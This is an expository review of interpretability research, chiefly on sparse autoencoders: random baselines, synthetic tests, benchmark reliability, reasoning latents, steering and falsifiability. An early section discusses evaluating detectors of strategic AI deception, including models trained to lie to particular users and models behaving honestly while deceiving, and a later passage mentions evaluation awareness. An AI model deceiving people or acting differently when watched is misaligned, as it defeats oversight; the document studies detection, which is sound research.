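Truth labels give researchers a useful test. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, and the probes judged translations between Spanish and English correctly 97% of the time, although the wording of the number statements gave no help. But the labels describe the world, so a perfect probe for belief will disagree with them whenever the model has a false belief. A researcher who trains and scores probes only on statements the model gets right cannot tell whether they detect truth or belief.

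Williams and colleagues describe a productive exchange on this point. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that earlier truth probes generalized badly. They also argued that information in a network counts as a belief only if the network uses it in a way that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions on the model. The interventions provided evidence about the model that truth labels alone could not.

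Deception is harder still, because it involves an aim as well as a belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are interested in strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to test a detector for it. Common substitutes all have another plausible description:

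| Example labelled as deception | What else it could be |
|---|---|
| A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice | a reflex triggered by a name |
| A model told to play a dishonest character | obedience to an instruction to write fiction |
| A model that contradicts what it says in other contexts | a prompt that changed what the model takes to be true |

A probe trained on the role-play examples might get an excellent score while detecting only role-play. Testing it on more role-play would not reveal this, just as testing the number probe on more "larger than" statements would not have revealed its problem. Researchers could report that they had a deception detector when they had come to use the word "deception" to mean only what was in their own prompts.

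Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. Researchers could try to detect false statements that the model disbelieves, without considering its aims, but they would still have to know what it believes. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues think is sound for current models but may not remain so. Or they could train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalizes to strategic ones, but they would need confirmed strategic cases to check.

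Better labels are possible in principle. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then goes out to play. The dog may only have learned that whining opens doors, and this is more likely if it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by varying what it is told about the person it is talking to and checking whether its false statements change accordingly. This would let them identify deception without relying on the probe. But the work is slow and depends on behaviour, and researchers want a detector mainly because a capable deceiver might behave exactly like an honest model.

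## Control experiments with random networks, random dictionaries and known answers

Labelling latents through careful tests of behaviour takes a lot of work, and most latents have no such labels. Researchers can still test the tool on cases where they know what it should find. An SAE fitted to an untrained network should do worse than one fitted to a trained network. An SAE fitted to artificial activations should recover the features used to build them.

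If an SAE gets the same score on a random network as on a trained one, the score is weak evidence, like the gradients on Cavalli-Sforza's maps. This doesn't show that the trained network's latents are artefacts that correspond to nothing in the network. Researchers need other evidence to show that, such as a list of the right answers.

### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

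| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Initial | all parameters, as they were before training |
| Re-randomized | all parameters, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | everything but the vectors that stand for tokens |
| Noise control | the input vectors, with a new one for every occurrence of a token |

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Explained variance was also similar for the trained and random versions in many settings.

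The noise control suggests that the random networks' scores depend on each token having a consistent starting vector. Even a random network starts from the same vector each time it receives the same token, and the vector it computes from this still depends on the token, so an SAE can find a direction for that token. Latents from the random networks included one active on "trainers", one on "papers", and one on "Stark", whether in "Starkville" or "Tony Stark". A language model can easily predict when such a latent will be active. When a token gets a new vector every time, as in the noise control, an SAE has no consistent direction to find for it.

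Random layers can also pass on sparse structure that they did not create. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z ,$$

which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could even make Gaussian noise easier to reconstruct from a few latents. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it. In either case, researchers can't infer from a good sparse reconstruction that training produced the structure.

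In the smaller Pythia models, however, the random versions scored clearly lower. Bricken and colleagues had also distinguished trained from random versions of their one-layer transformer by interpretability scores. Other researchers had found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way meaningful words are.

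They also proposed a simple measure of how abstract a latent is. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy alone can't measure abstractness, because the noise control's latents also had high entropy, since a latent with no pattern spreads over many tokens too. The combination of high entropy and a high interpretability score distinguished the trained model. The experiment that shows the weakness of the average score therefore also provides some evidence that training produces a different kind of latent.

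Several participants in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the scoring method, since single-token latents are the easiest to describe. They pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had already examined latents from a random network in 2023 and found that many were single-token latents and the rest made little sense. Another result from Heap and colleagues supports this explanation. An SAE for Pythia-1B with a very small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed activations much worse, but its interpretability scores were about the same.

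The "trainers" latent isn't really an artefact either, because the random network does carry the token's identity and the SAE correctly detects it. But a high average score doesn't mean the network has learned anything.

### Artificial activations with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space as features. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents, 20 of them active on average, to match the true dictionary size and sparsity. They measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest latent, and counted values above 0.8 as success.

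| How often features occur | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | about 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some far more often than others | 0.71 for all four | 43% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of activations instead of a fixed number for each, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features when all were equally common. When frequencies were unequal, TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others with the same explained variance, so explained variance did not reflect the difference.

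A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations without finding the features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one best aligned with a given activation will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and will reproduce $0.35^2 \approx 12\%$ of its squared length. If each further direction did as well on the remainder, twenty directions would leave only $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$. A dictionary without a single true feature could therefore reconstruct very well, given a good enough way of choosing latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report a failure of this sort in *SynthSAEBench*, where matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, exploited the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the true ones.

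The figure of 7–9% makes the failure with unequal frequencies sound worse than it is. The most common features occurred about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The SAEs recovered mostly common features, so TopK probably missed little of what usually occurs in an activation, though that would not reassure someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept.

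TopK's success also depends on the researcher setting the right number of active latents (L0). Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when L0 rose from 20 to 50. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in toy models that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high. Their results on a small Gemma model suggest that L0 is too low in most SAEs in use. But the right L0 is not enough, because Korznikov and colleagues used it for all four kinds of SAE and not all of them recovered the features well.

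The latents in this experiment can justifiably be called artefacts, since most latents of the failing SAEs matched no feature. This conclusion holds for artificial activations, and how far it extends to language models depends on how similar their activations are to the artificial ones. Heap and colleagues ran an easier test, with 512 features in 256 dimensions, in which SAEs recovered nearly all the features if the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because researchers often use 32 latents per dimension, but nobody knows how many features a real model has.

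The same ratio is also harder to handle in 100 dimensions. Two random directions there typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features disturb the reading of any one of them by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$, while the feature itself contributes about 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, if feature directions were random, even 160 active features would disturb the reading by only about $\sqrt{160/2304} \approx 0.26$.

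But the artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real ones do not. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 100 active latents, TopK had an explained variance of 0.95, and a feature's best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.83. For Matryoshka, the figures were 0.84 and 0.38. The SAEs that reconstructed better in this test mostly recovered features better too, so explained variance helped to rank them. But a researcher who saw only Matryoshka's explained variance would hardly have guessed how poorly its latents matched the features.

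### Dictionaries that stay random

For real language models, where the features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if part of it never learns. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three restricted kinds:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
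- The soft-frozen decoder may turn its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Besides explained variance and interpretability, they used two scores from standard benchmarks. For probing, they picked the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. For editing, they replaced latent values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

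The abstract compares fully trained SAEs with the baselines on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87), probing (0.72 against 0.69) and editing (0.72 against 0.73). The scores are close, but the baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The probing score comes from a frozen decoder, and the editing score comes from a soft-frozen one that scored only 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder used for probing was also not wholly random, because its directions were drawn from a distribution with the covariance of real activations.

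Across all layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the restricted ones on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. So "match" is too strong overall, though the gaps are often small enough to be worrying.

A partly frozen SAE can still learn. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for these two scores, because its encoder is still trained. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control. Its probing score was 0.64, and about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

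The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction of length one that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. The restriction permits a turn of 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions almost every feature direction is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so training can choose $u$ to point along a feature and give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. They infer that the SAE works by combining nearly fixed random directions with tiny adjustments. But the calculation rules out only a close match, and a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature could still be useful.

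They also tried stricter limits, which let one see how much the freedom is worth. For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with directions that started out uniformly random, the results were:

| Lowest similarity allowed | Length free to learn | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
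| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| completely fixed | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Probing scores hardly depend on the decoder, as expected. Explained variance and editing scores fall steeply between the last two rows, when the SAE can no longer adjust its decoder directions at all. The small learned adjustments evidently contributed much of both scores, which supports the objection. Still, the editing score dropped only from 0.72 to 0.68 when every direction had to stay within about 18 degrees of a random one, so a high editing score is poor evidence that latents point along features.

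In other layers, the editing score barely measures anything. One frozen variant on Llama reconstructed nothing, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They go further at one point. Restricted TopK SAEs also score well on Gemma, and they infer from this that TopK's advantage in recovering artificial features doesn't carry over to real models. But by their own argument, these scores cannot show whether an SAE has recovered features, so they don't support that inference.

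They also observed that reconstruction had nearly reached its final quality after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to their random starting points. However, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that agreement between SAEs with different seeds, which at first was no higher than between random dictionaries, kept growing long after reconstruction had stopped improving.

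### How a perfect dictionary scores

A weak score may also fail to identify a good SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used collection. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, and built a perfect one by hand from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features.

One of the scores, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on misleading examples, such as ones where all the doctors are men. Researchers then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the usual setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin deleted 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between score and true quality. Another score, targeted probe perturbation,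 had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality at its usual setting. With 500 deletions, both scores also fell while SAEs were training on Gemma, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

Probing did much better. Its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.48 and 0.87 for features within the SAEs' capacity. But probing accuracy reaches its ceiling early. At the setting with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE classified single features with more than 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

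These results are a reason not to treat low scores as proof of artefacts, just as the random baselines are a reason not to treat high scores as proof of features. They also affect comparisons between SAE designs. When Chanin compared four similar designs on Gemma with three seeds each, the best design on several of the scores was different for each seed.

### Which latents are related to a task

All these scores average over many latents, but researchers usually make claims about particular ones. They often search thousands of latents for ones related to a task, and many will look related by chance. If 32,768 latents had nothing to do with sentiment, a test with a 5% error rate would still pick out about 1,600 of them.

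Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method for this problem called knockoffs. For each latent, the method generates an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the labels. A classifier then receives the latents and their knockoffs together, and each latent gets the statistic

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

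where $\beta_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives to the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its knockoff. For an irrelevant latent the two are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method selects the latents above the lowest threshold $t$ for which

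$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1 ,$$

which keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

Enkhbayar used the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a value of −0.158 or lower.

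The guarantee assumes that the distribution of the latents is known, and Enkhbayar approximated it with a Gaussian. Some of the selected latents were active on only about 5% of the inputs. A variable that is almost always zero is far from Gaussian, so the true rate of false discoveries may be higher than 10%.

"Real" in the title means only that a latent helps to predict the sentiment labels, given the other latents. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but they would include a latent for commas or actors' names even if it faithfully captured something in the network. Selection also doesn't show that the network learned anything. A random network could easily have a latent that is active only on "awful", and the method would be right to select it. Knockoffs are a sound way to shorten a list of candidates before testing them by intervention, but they can't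 settle whether latents are artefacts.

### Latents for reasoning

Several groups have reported latents for reasoning. They usually compare text in which a model reasons step by step with other text, and pick the latents whose activity differs most. But reasoning text also contains typical words, such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that a sparsity penalty favours latents for these words over latents for the reasoning itself.

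Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along a direction for "wait". The rest of the activation, also of length 1, represents the reasoning and has a component of 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The SAE's dictionary contains exactly these 101 directions, which are all perpendicular. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the best value for each latent is its component minus 0.2 (which is $\lambda/2$), or zero if that is negative. The "wait" latent is therefore 0.8 and the other 100 are zero, although their directions account for half of the activation's squared length. Even with a perfect dictionary, the SAE keeps the "wait" component and drops the reasoning.

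To see whether this happens in practice, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data. They then inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most activated each latent into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active. These figures include increases as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, and they use each latent's strongest response across several kinds of insertion. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of the latents had a large response.

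They then examined 248 latents that had not responded. The language model Gemini 3 Pro studied examples of each latent's activity, guessed at the pattern, and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

1. Text without reasoning that fitted the pattern. It counted if the latent reached at least half of its highest value on the original reasoning text.
2. A rewrite of reasoning text that kept the meaning but changed the wording. It counted if the latent stayed below a twentieth of that value.

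Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each. It classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning latents. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

This experiment refutes labels more directly than any average score could. If a latent labelled "reasoning" does not activate when the same argument is reworded, the label is wrong. The latent may still correspond to something in the network, since a model that writes solutions could well represent that it is starting to lay out a plan. The result therefore does not show that these latents are artefacts, or that the models lack internal variables for reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that such variables could be spread over many latents or take a non-linear form.

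They also amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B and gave the model difficult science and mathematics questions. Accuracy never rose, and on the science questions it fell from 38% to 14% in one case. They rightly give this result little weight, because strong steering in almost any direction can make a model's answers worse.

None of the 248 latents passed, but the test may have been one that no latent could pass. Each latent had to withstand a capable model that was looking for exceptions, and few labels of any kind have none. One way to check would be to run the same procedure on latents with well-supported labels. Even the Arabic-script latent A/1/3450 might fail, since about 2% of the tokens on which it was most active were not in Arabic script.

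## Are the results impossible to refute?

A test that no latent could pass reveals little about latents, and neither does a test that no latent could fail. Critics of SAEs and similar tools may suspect that most of the evidence for them comes from tests that could not have failed. Put as an argument, the charge is:

1. The tool returns components whatever data it receives.
2. "Feature" means whatever the tool returns.
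3. Every mismatch between the components and the network has an explanation that spares the tool.
4. Researchers score success on the tool's own output.

So no result could count against the tool.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory belongs to science only if it rules out some possible observation. He knew that people can rescue almost any theory from an observation that contradicts it. Someone who sees a black swan can keep believing that all swans are white by deciding that this bird is not a swan. Popper therefore also asked scientists not to rescue theories in ways that make them harder to test.

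The charge that the results are impossible to refute could mean that the claim "this latent is a feature of the network" rules nothing out. It could also mean that the claim does rule something out, but researchers explain away observations that contradict it. In both cases the charge is about a claim people make using an SAE, since the SAE itself, like a microscope, is neither true nor false.

### A tool that always returns something

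An SAE does return directions for any activations, but most statistical methods also return a result for any data. This is harmless if a bad result comes with a bad score. For example, given the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), the usual method for fitting a straight line returns the flat line $y = 2$, but it also returns an explained variance of zero, so nobody would take the line seriously.

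SAEs have scores too, and these could have been bad. Nobody knew in advance that a few dozen directions out of many thousands would rebuild most of a language model's activations. However, the random baselines showed that some of the usual scores are also good when there is little to find. That is a reason to use better scores and controls, but it doesn't make the tool irrefutable.

### What the word "feature" commits anyone to

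If "feature" means "latent", then "SAEs find features" is true by definition, but many researchers define the word differently when asked. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which researchers posit and then have to discover. Under this definition, a latent can fail to match a feature.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. This can't help much, because if an explanation turns out to be unfalsifiable, the definition only implies that it isn't mechanistic interpretability. Their criterion for a faithful explanation is more useful. It requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer to closely match the network's own activations, so an explanation can fail even if it predicts every output correctly.

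Some papers, including *Position*, use "feature" for whatever an SAE unit computes. This makes "the SAE found features" true by definition, but the other claims in *Position* can still be tested. For example, *Position* calls a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and researchers can find that they don't.

### Excuses and repairs

The premise about mismatches is harder to dismiss. If a latent splits in a larger dictionary, perhaps the network makes finer distinctions. If the reconstruction leaves something out, perhaps the dictionary is too small. If suppressing a latent changes nothing, perhaps another part of the network does the same job. If a label fails on new text, perhaps the label was bad and the latent is fine. Any of these explanations may be true in a particular case, so researchers can't simply forbid them.

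Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who developed Popper's ideas, thought that good science often looks like this. He described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions that its members agree to keep, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. He judged these changes by whether they led to new predictions that proved correct. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers again supposed that there was an unknown planet, but that planet does not exist.

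Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if its repairs only accommodate what people already know.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize, could serve as the hard core of mechanistic interpretability. No single failure to understand a network would refute it, which is acceptable by Lakatos's standard, but the auxiliary assumptions need testing. One such assumption is that the missing part of an activation consists of features too rare for the dictionary used. Like the prediction of an unknown planet, this assumption is useful if researchers specify where to look and somebody looks.

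So every mismatch can probably be interpreted in a way that doesn't fault the tool. Mismatches can still count against the tool, because anyone who adopts such an interpretation is committed to a further claim.

### AxBench and the reply to it

Researchers no longer score SAEs only on the SAEs' own output, though much of the field once did. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detecting a concept in a text and on steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs so that it writes about a given concept. The concepts came from the published labels of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, so each concept had a latent that supposedly stood for it. This should have given the SAEs an advantage.

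For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12 + 1 + \tfrac12} = 1.5 ,$$

and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A model that can only babble about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore gets nothing. For detection, the score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the averages were:

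| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, or asking a model whether it is present | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
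| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

The two SAE rows show that much of the SAE's poor detection came from its labels. The dictionary usually contained a latent that detected the concept far better than the one with the matching label. But even that latent did only about as well as counting words, which also suggests that the detection task was rather easy. It was no better at steering than the latent with the matching label.

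Wu and colleagues suggested that the SAEs' poor results were at least partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. This explanation would make the results weaker evidence against SAEs, but it also predicts that SAEs should steer better with better labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that prediction in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little influence on the output, and steered Gemma-2-9B with the latents from the 50 best matches. They had tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, so the other layer and the remaining four forums were a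 fair test.

On several forums the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting, so the claim in the paper's full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is true only for some baselines. The comparison with LoRA is also generous to the latents, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench rather than running it on their own, simpler topics. Prompting, which they did rerun, scored higher on these topics than it had before, and LoRA might have too. They also selected the best matches from very large dictionaries, whereas AxBench sampled labels, so they showed that some latents steer well but not that a typical one does.

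Still, this was a fruitful repair by Lakatos's standard, because the prediction could have failed and came at least partly true. Surprisingly, when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering latents by their influence on the output, the steering scores fell only a little. Latents that were active on posts about a topic often pushed the model towards writing about that topic, although nobody had selected them for that. The tags came from forum users and the ratings from a separate language model, so neither depended on the SAE.

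### DeepMind's change of priorities

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers trained directly on a network's activations. *Position* reports that the SAE classifiers did no better on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also did no better when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. A short list of meaningful variables should help most in these conditions, so the result counts more against SAEs than a failure on plentiful, clean data would have. Kantamneni and colleagues also found simple methods that could match SAEs at spotting spurious correlations and bad datasets, though they left open whether SAEs help with other tasks.

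Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar failure in 2025. Linear probes did better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Because of this and parallel work, they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. By the end of the year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced the team's broader move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal that is hard to measure directly. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this move with work at Anthropic on a Claude model's awareness of being evaluated, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

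At least one claim about SAEs was refutable, the claim that they would help with this kind of task. The DeepMind team gave a test result as a reason for supporting the programme less, and the test could have gone the other way. The loss of support alone wouldn't show that the claim was refutable, because people also abandon irrefutable ideas out of boredom or because something newer comes along.

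But the team gave up a bet that SAEs would be useful, and its result does not show that latents fail to match features. *Position* attributes such defeats to the information lost when an activation is reconstructed, which puts a classifier that works from latents at a disadvantage. Someone could accept all these negative results and still believe that SAE dictionaries list the features of networks.

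### When theory and apparatus grow up together

In 1992 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a subtler way for a science to become hard to refute, which he called self-vindication. As a laboratory science matures, researchers adjust its theories, apparatus and methods of analysis until they fit each other. They test the theories with instruments that developed alongside them, often on phenomena that occur only in laboratories. Hacking used this to explain why established laboratory sciences are so stable. He did not mean that their theories were false or that a good fit was easy to achieve.

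In SAE research, the theory is that activations are sparse sums of directions, and SAEs are built to find exactly such sums. Feature splitting and absorption appear only in trained SAEs, and researchers have responded to them by redesigning the SAE. If they kept doing this until the theory, the tool and the results all agreed, we would learn little about networks from that agreement alone.

But Hacking was explaining stability, and SAE research has little of it. Dictionaries change with the random seed, designers keep replacing one kind of SAE with another, and DeepMind's team changed course within two years of "Towards Monosemanticity". Theory, tools and data evidently do not yet fit each other well enough to be self-vindicating. Hacking's account may become more relevant if researchers ever reach agreement, because they will then need to ask how much of that agreement they produced by adjusting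 the three to fit.

### A successful intervention that bypasses the normal computation

Interventions test a latent against the network's behaviour, which seems to make the results refutable, but an intervention can succeed without showing how the network normally works. An earlier example showed that copying a direction from one activation to another can create a connection the network doesn't normally have. Lamsiyah and colleagues add a version in which the normal route is also visible, and the intervention reproduces the correct output without involving it.

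Suppose an activation consists of three numbers and the network's output is $h_2 + h_3$. On text A the activation is $(2, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. On text B the activation is $(0, 0, 0)$ and the output is 0. $h_1$ differs between the texts but doesn't affect the output. $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is zero on both texts, so the whole difference in output comes from $h_3$.

Now suppose that a researcher has a latent with the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ and copies A's component along $v$ into B:

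$$h_B' = h_B + v\,\big(v \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big) = (1, 1, 0) .$$

The output is now 1, the same as for A. Everything about the latent looks right, since it distinguishes A from B and carries A's output over to B. Yet $h_3$ has not changed. Copying the numbers separately exposes the mistake:

| Copied from A to B | B's new activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the component along $v$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
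| $h_1$ | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_2$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

In a real network, nobody knows which numbers to copy separately, because finding the right parts is the problem the researcher started with. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that an intervention can cause the output and still reveal nothing about how the network normally produces it. They do not suggest that all SAEs fail like this.

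Interventions can mislead in the opposite direction too. If the network kept a spare copy of $h_3$ and used whichever copy was larger, setting one of them to zero would change nothing. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use $h_3$.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The strength of the charge depends on what people are claiming. "The tool is useful for this task" is plainly refutable, and researchers have refuted several such claims. They only need to name the task and the rival method, and specify the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which strengthening a circuit of SAE latents improved Gemma-2-2B's classification of film reviews. The score rose from 45 to 82 with one prompt and from 86 to 89 with another, so "SAEs improve sentiment classification" is too vague a description of either result.

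The claim "this direction affects this behaviour" can also be refuted, provided that the researcher specifies the behaviour and the inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists common, observable ways for such claims to go wrong. Changing a supposed feature may affect several behaviours at once, work on one input but fail on a similar one, or have the same effect as changing a quite different feature. A direction fitted to scrambled labels, as in Eftekharizadeh's study, provides a further check.

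People who make this claim often also assume a stronger one, that the network normally uses the direction to produce the behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen come close to saying this when they write that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" labels of latents. The example with three numbers shows why successful steering would not confirm those labels.

The charge is closest to right for the claim that "the dictionary lists the network's features". People seldom define "features" here or say how many missing and spurious entries they would tolerate, and without those details the claim rules out almost nothing. It is easy to make more precise, for instance as the claim that the latents are all of the network's own units, so that training with another seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose's experiments with different seeds refute that version. Intermediate versions, such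 as the claim that the most stable latents correspond to features, deserve testing. But evidence that one latent steers well, or that an SAE is useful for some task, is not evidence that the whole list is correct.

### Describing the phenomenon beforehand

The simplest proposed remedy is to state what a latent or neuron is supposed to represent before testing it. Lee and colleagues give an example from translation. "The doctor lost a stethoscope" does not reveal the doctor's gender, but a Spanish translation has to specify it. Suppose a neuron makes the model use the masculine form, and in the researcher's texts all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. "The neuron responds to doctors" and "the neuron responds to men" then fit the results equally well, but only the first would show that the model infers gender from a profession. A researcher who has to pick one description beforehand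 will notice that the test needs female doctors, or men with other jobs.

The weakness of this remedy is that the initial description may be poor. If researchers had had to keep describing Othello discs as black and white, they would still believe that the network encodes the board non-linearly. They need to be free to change the description, as long as they test the new one on fresh data.

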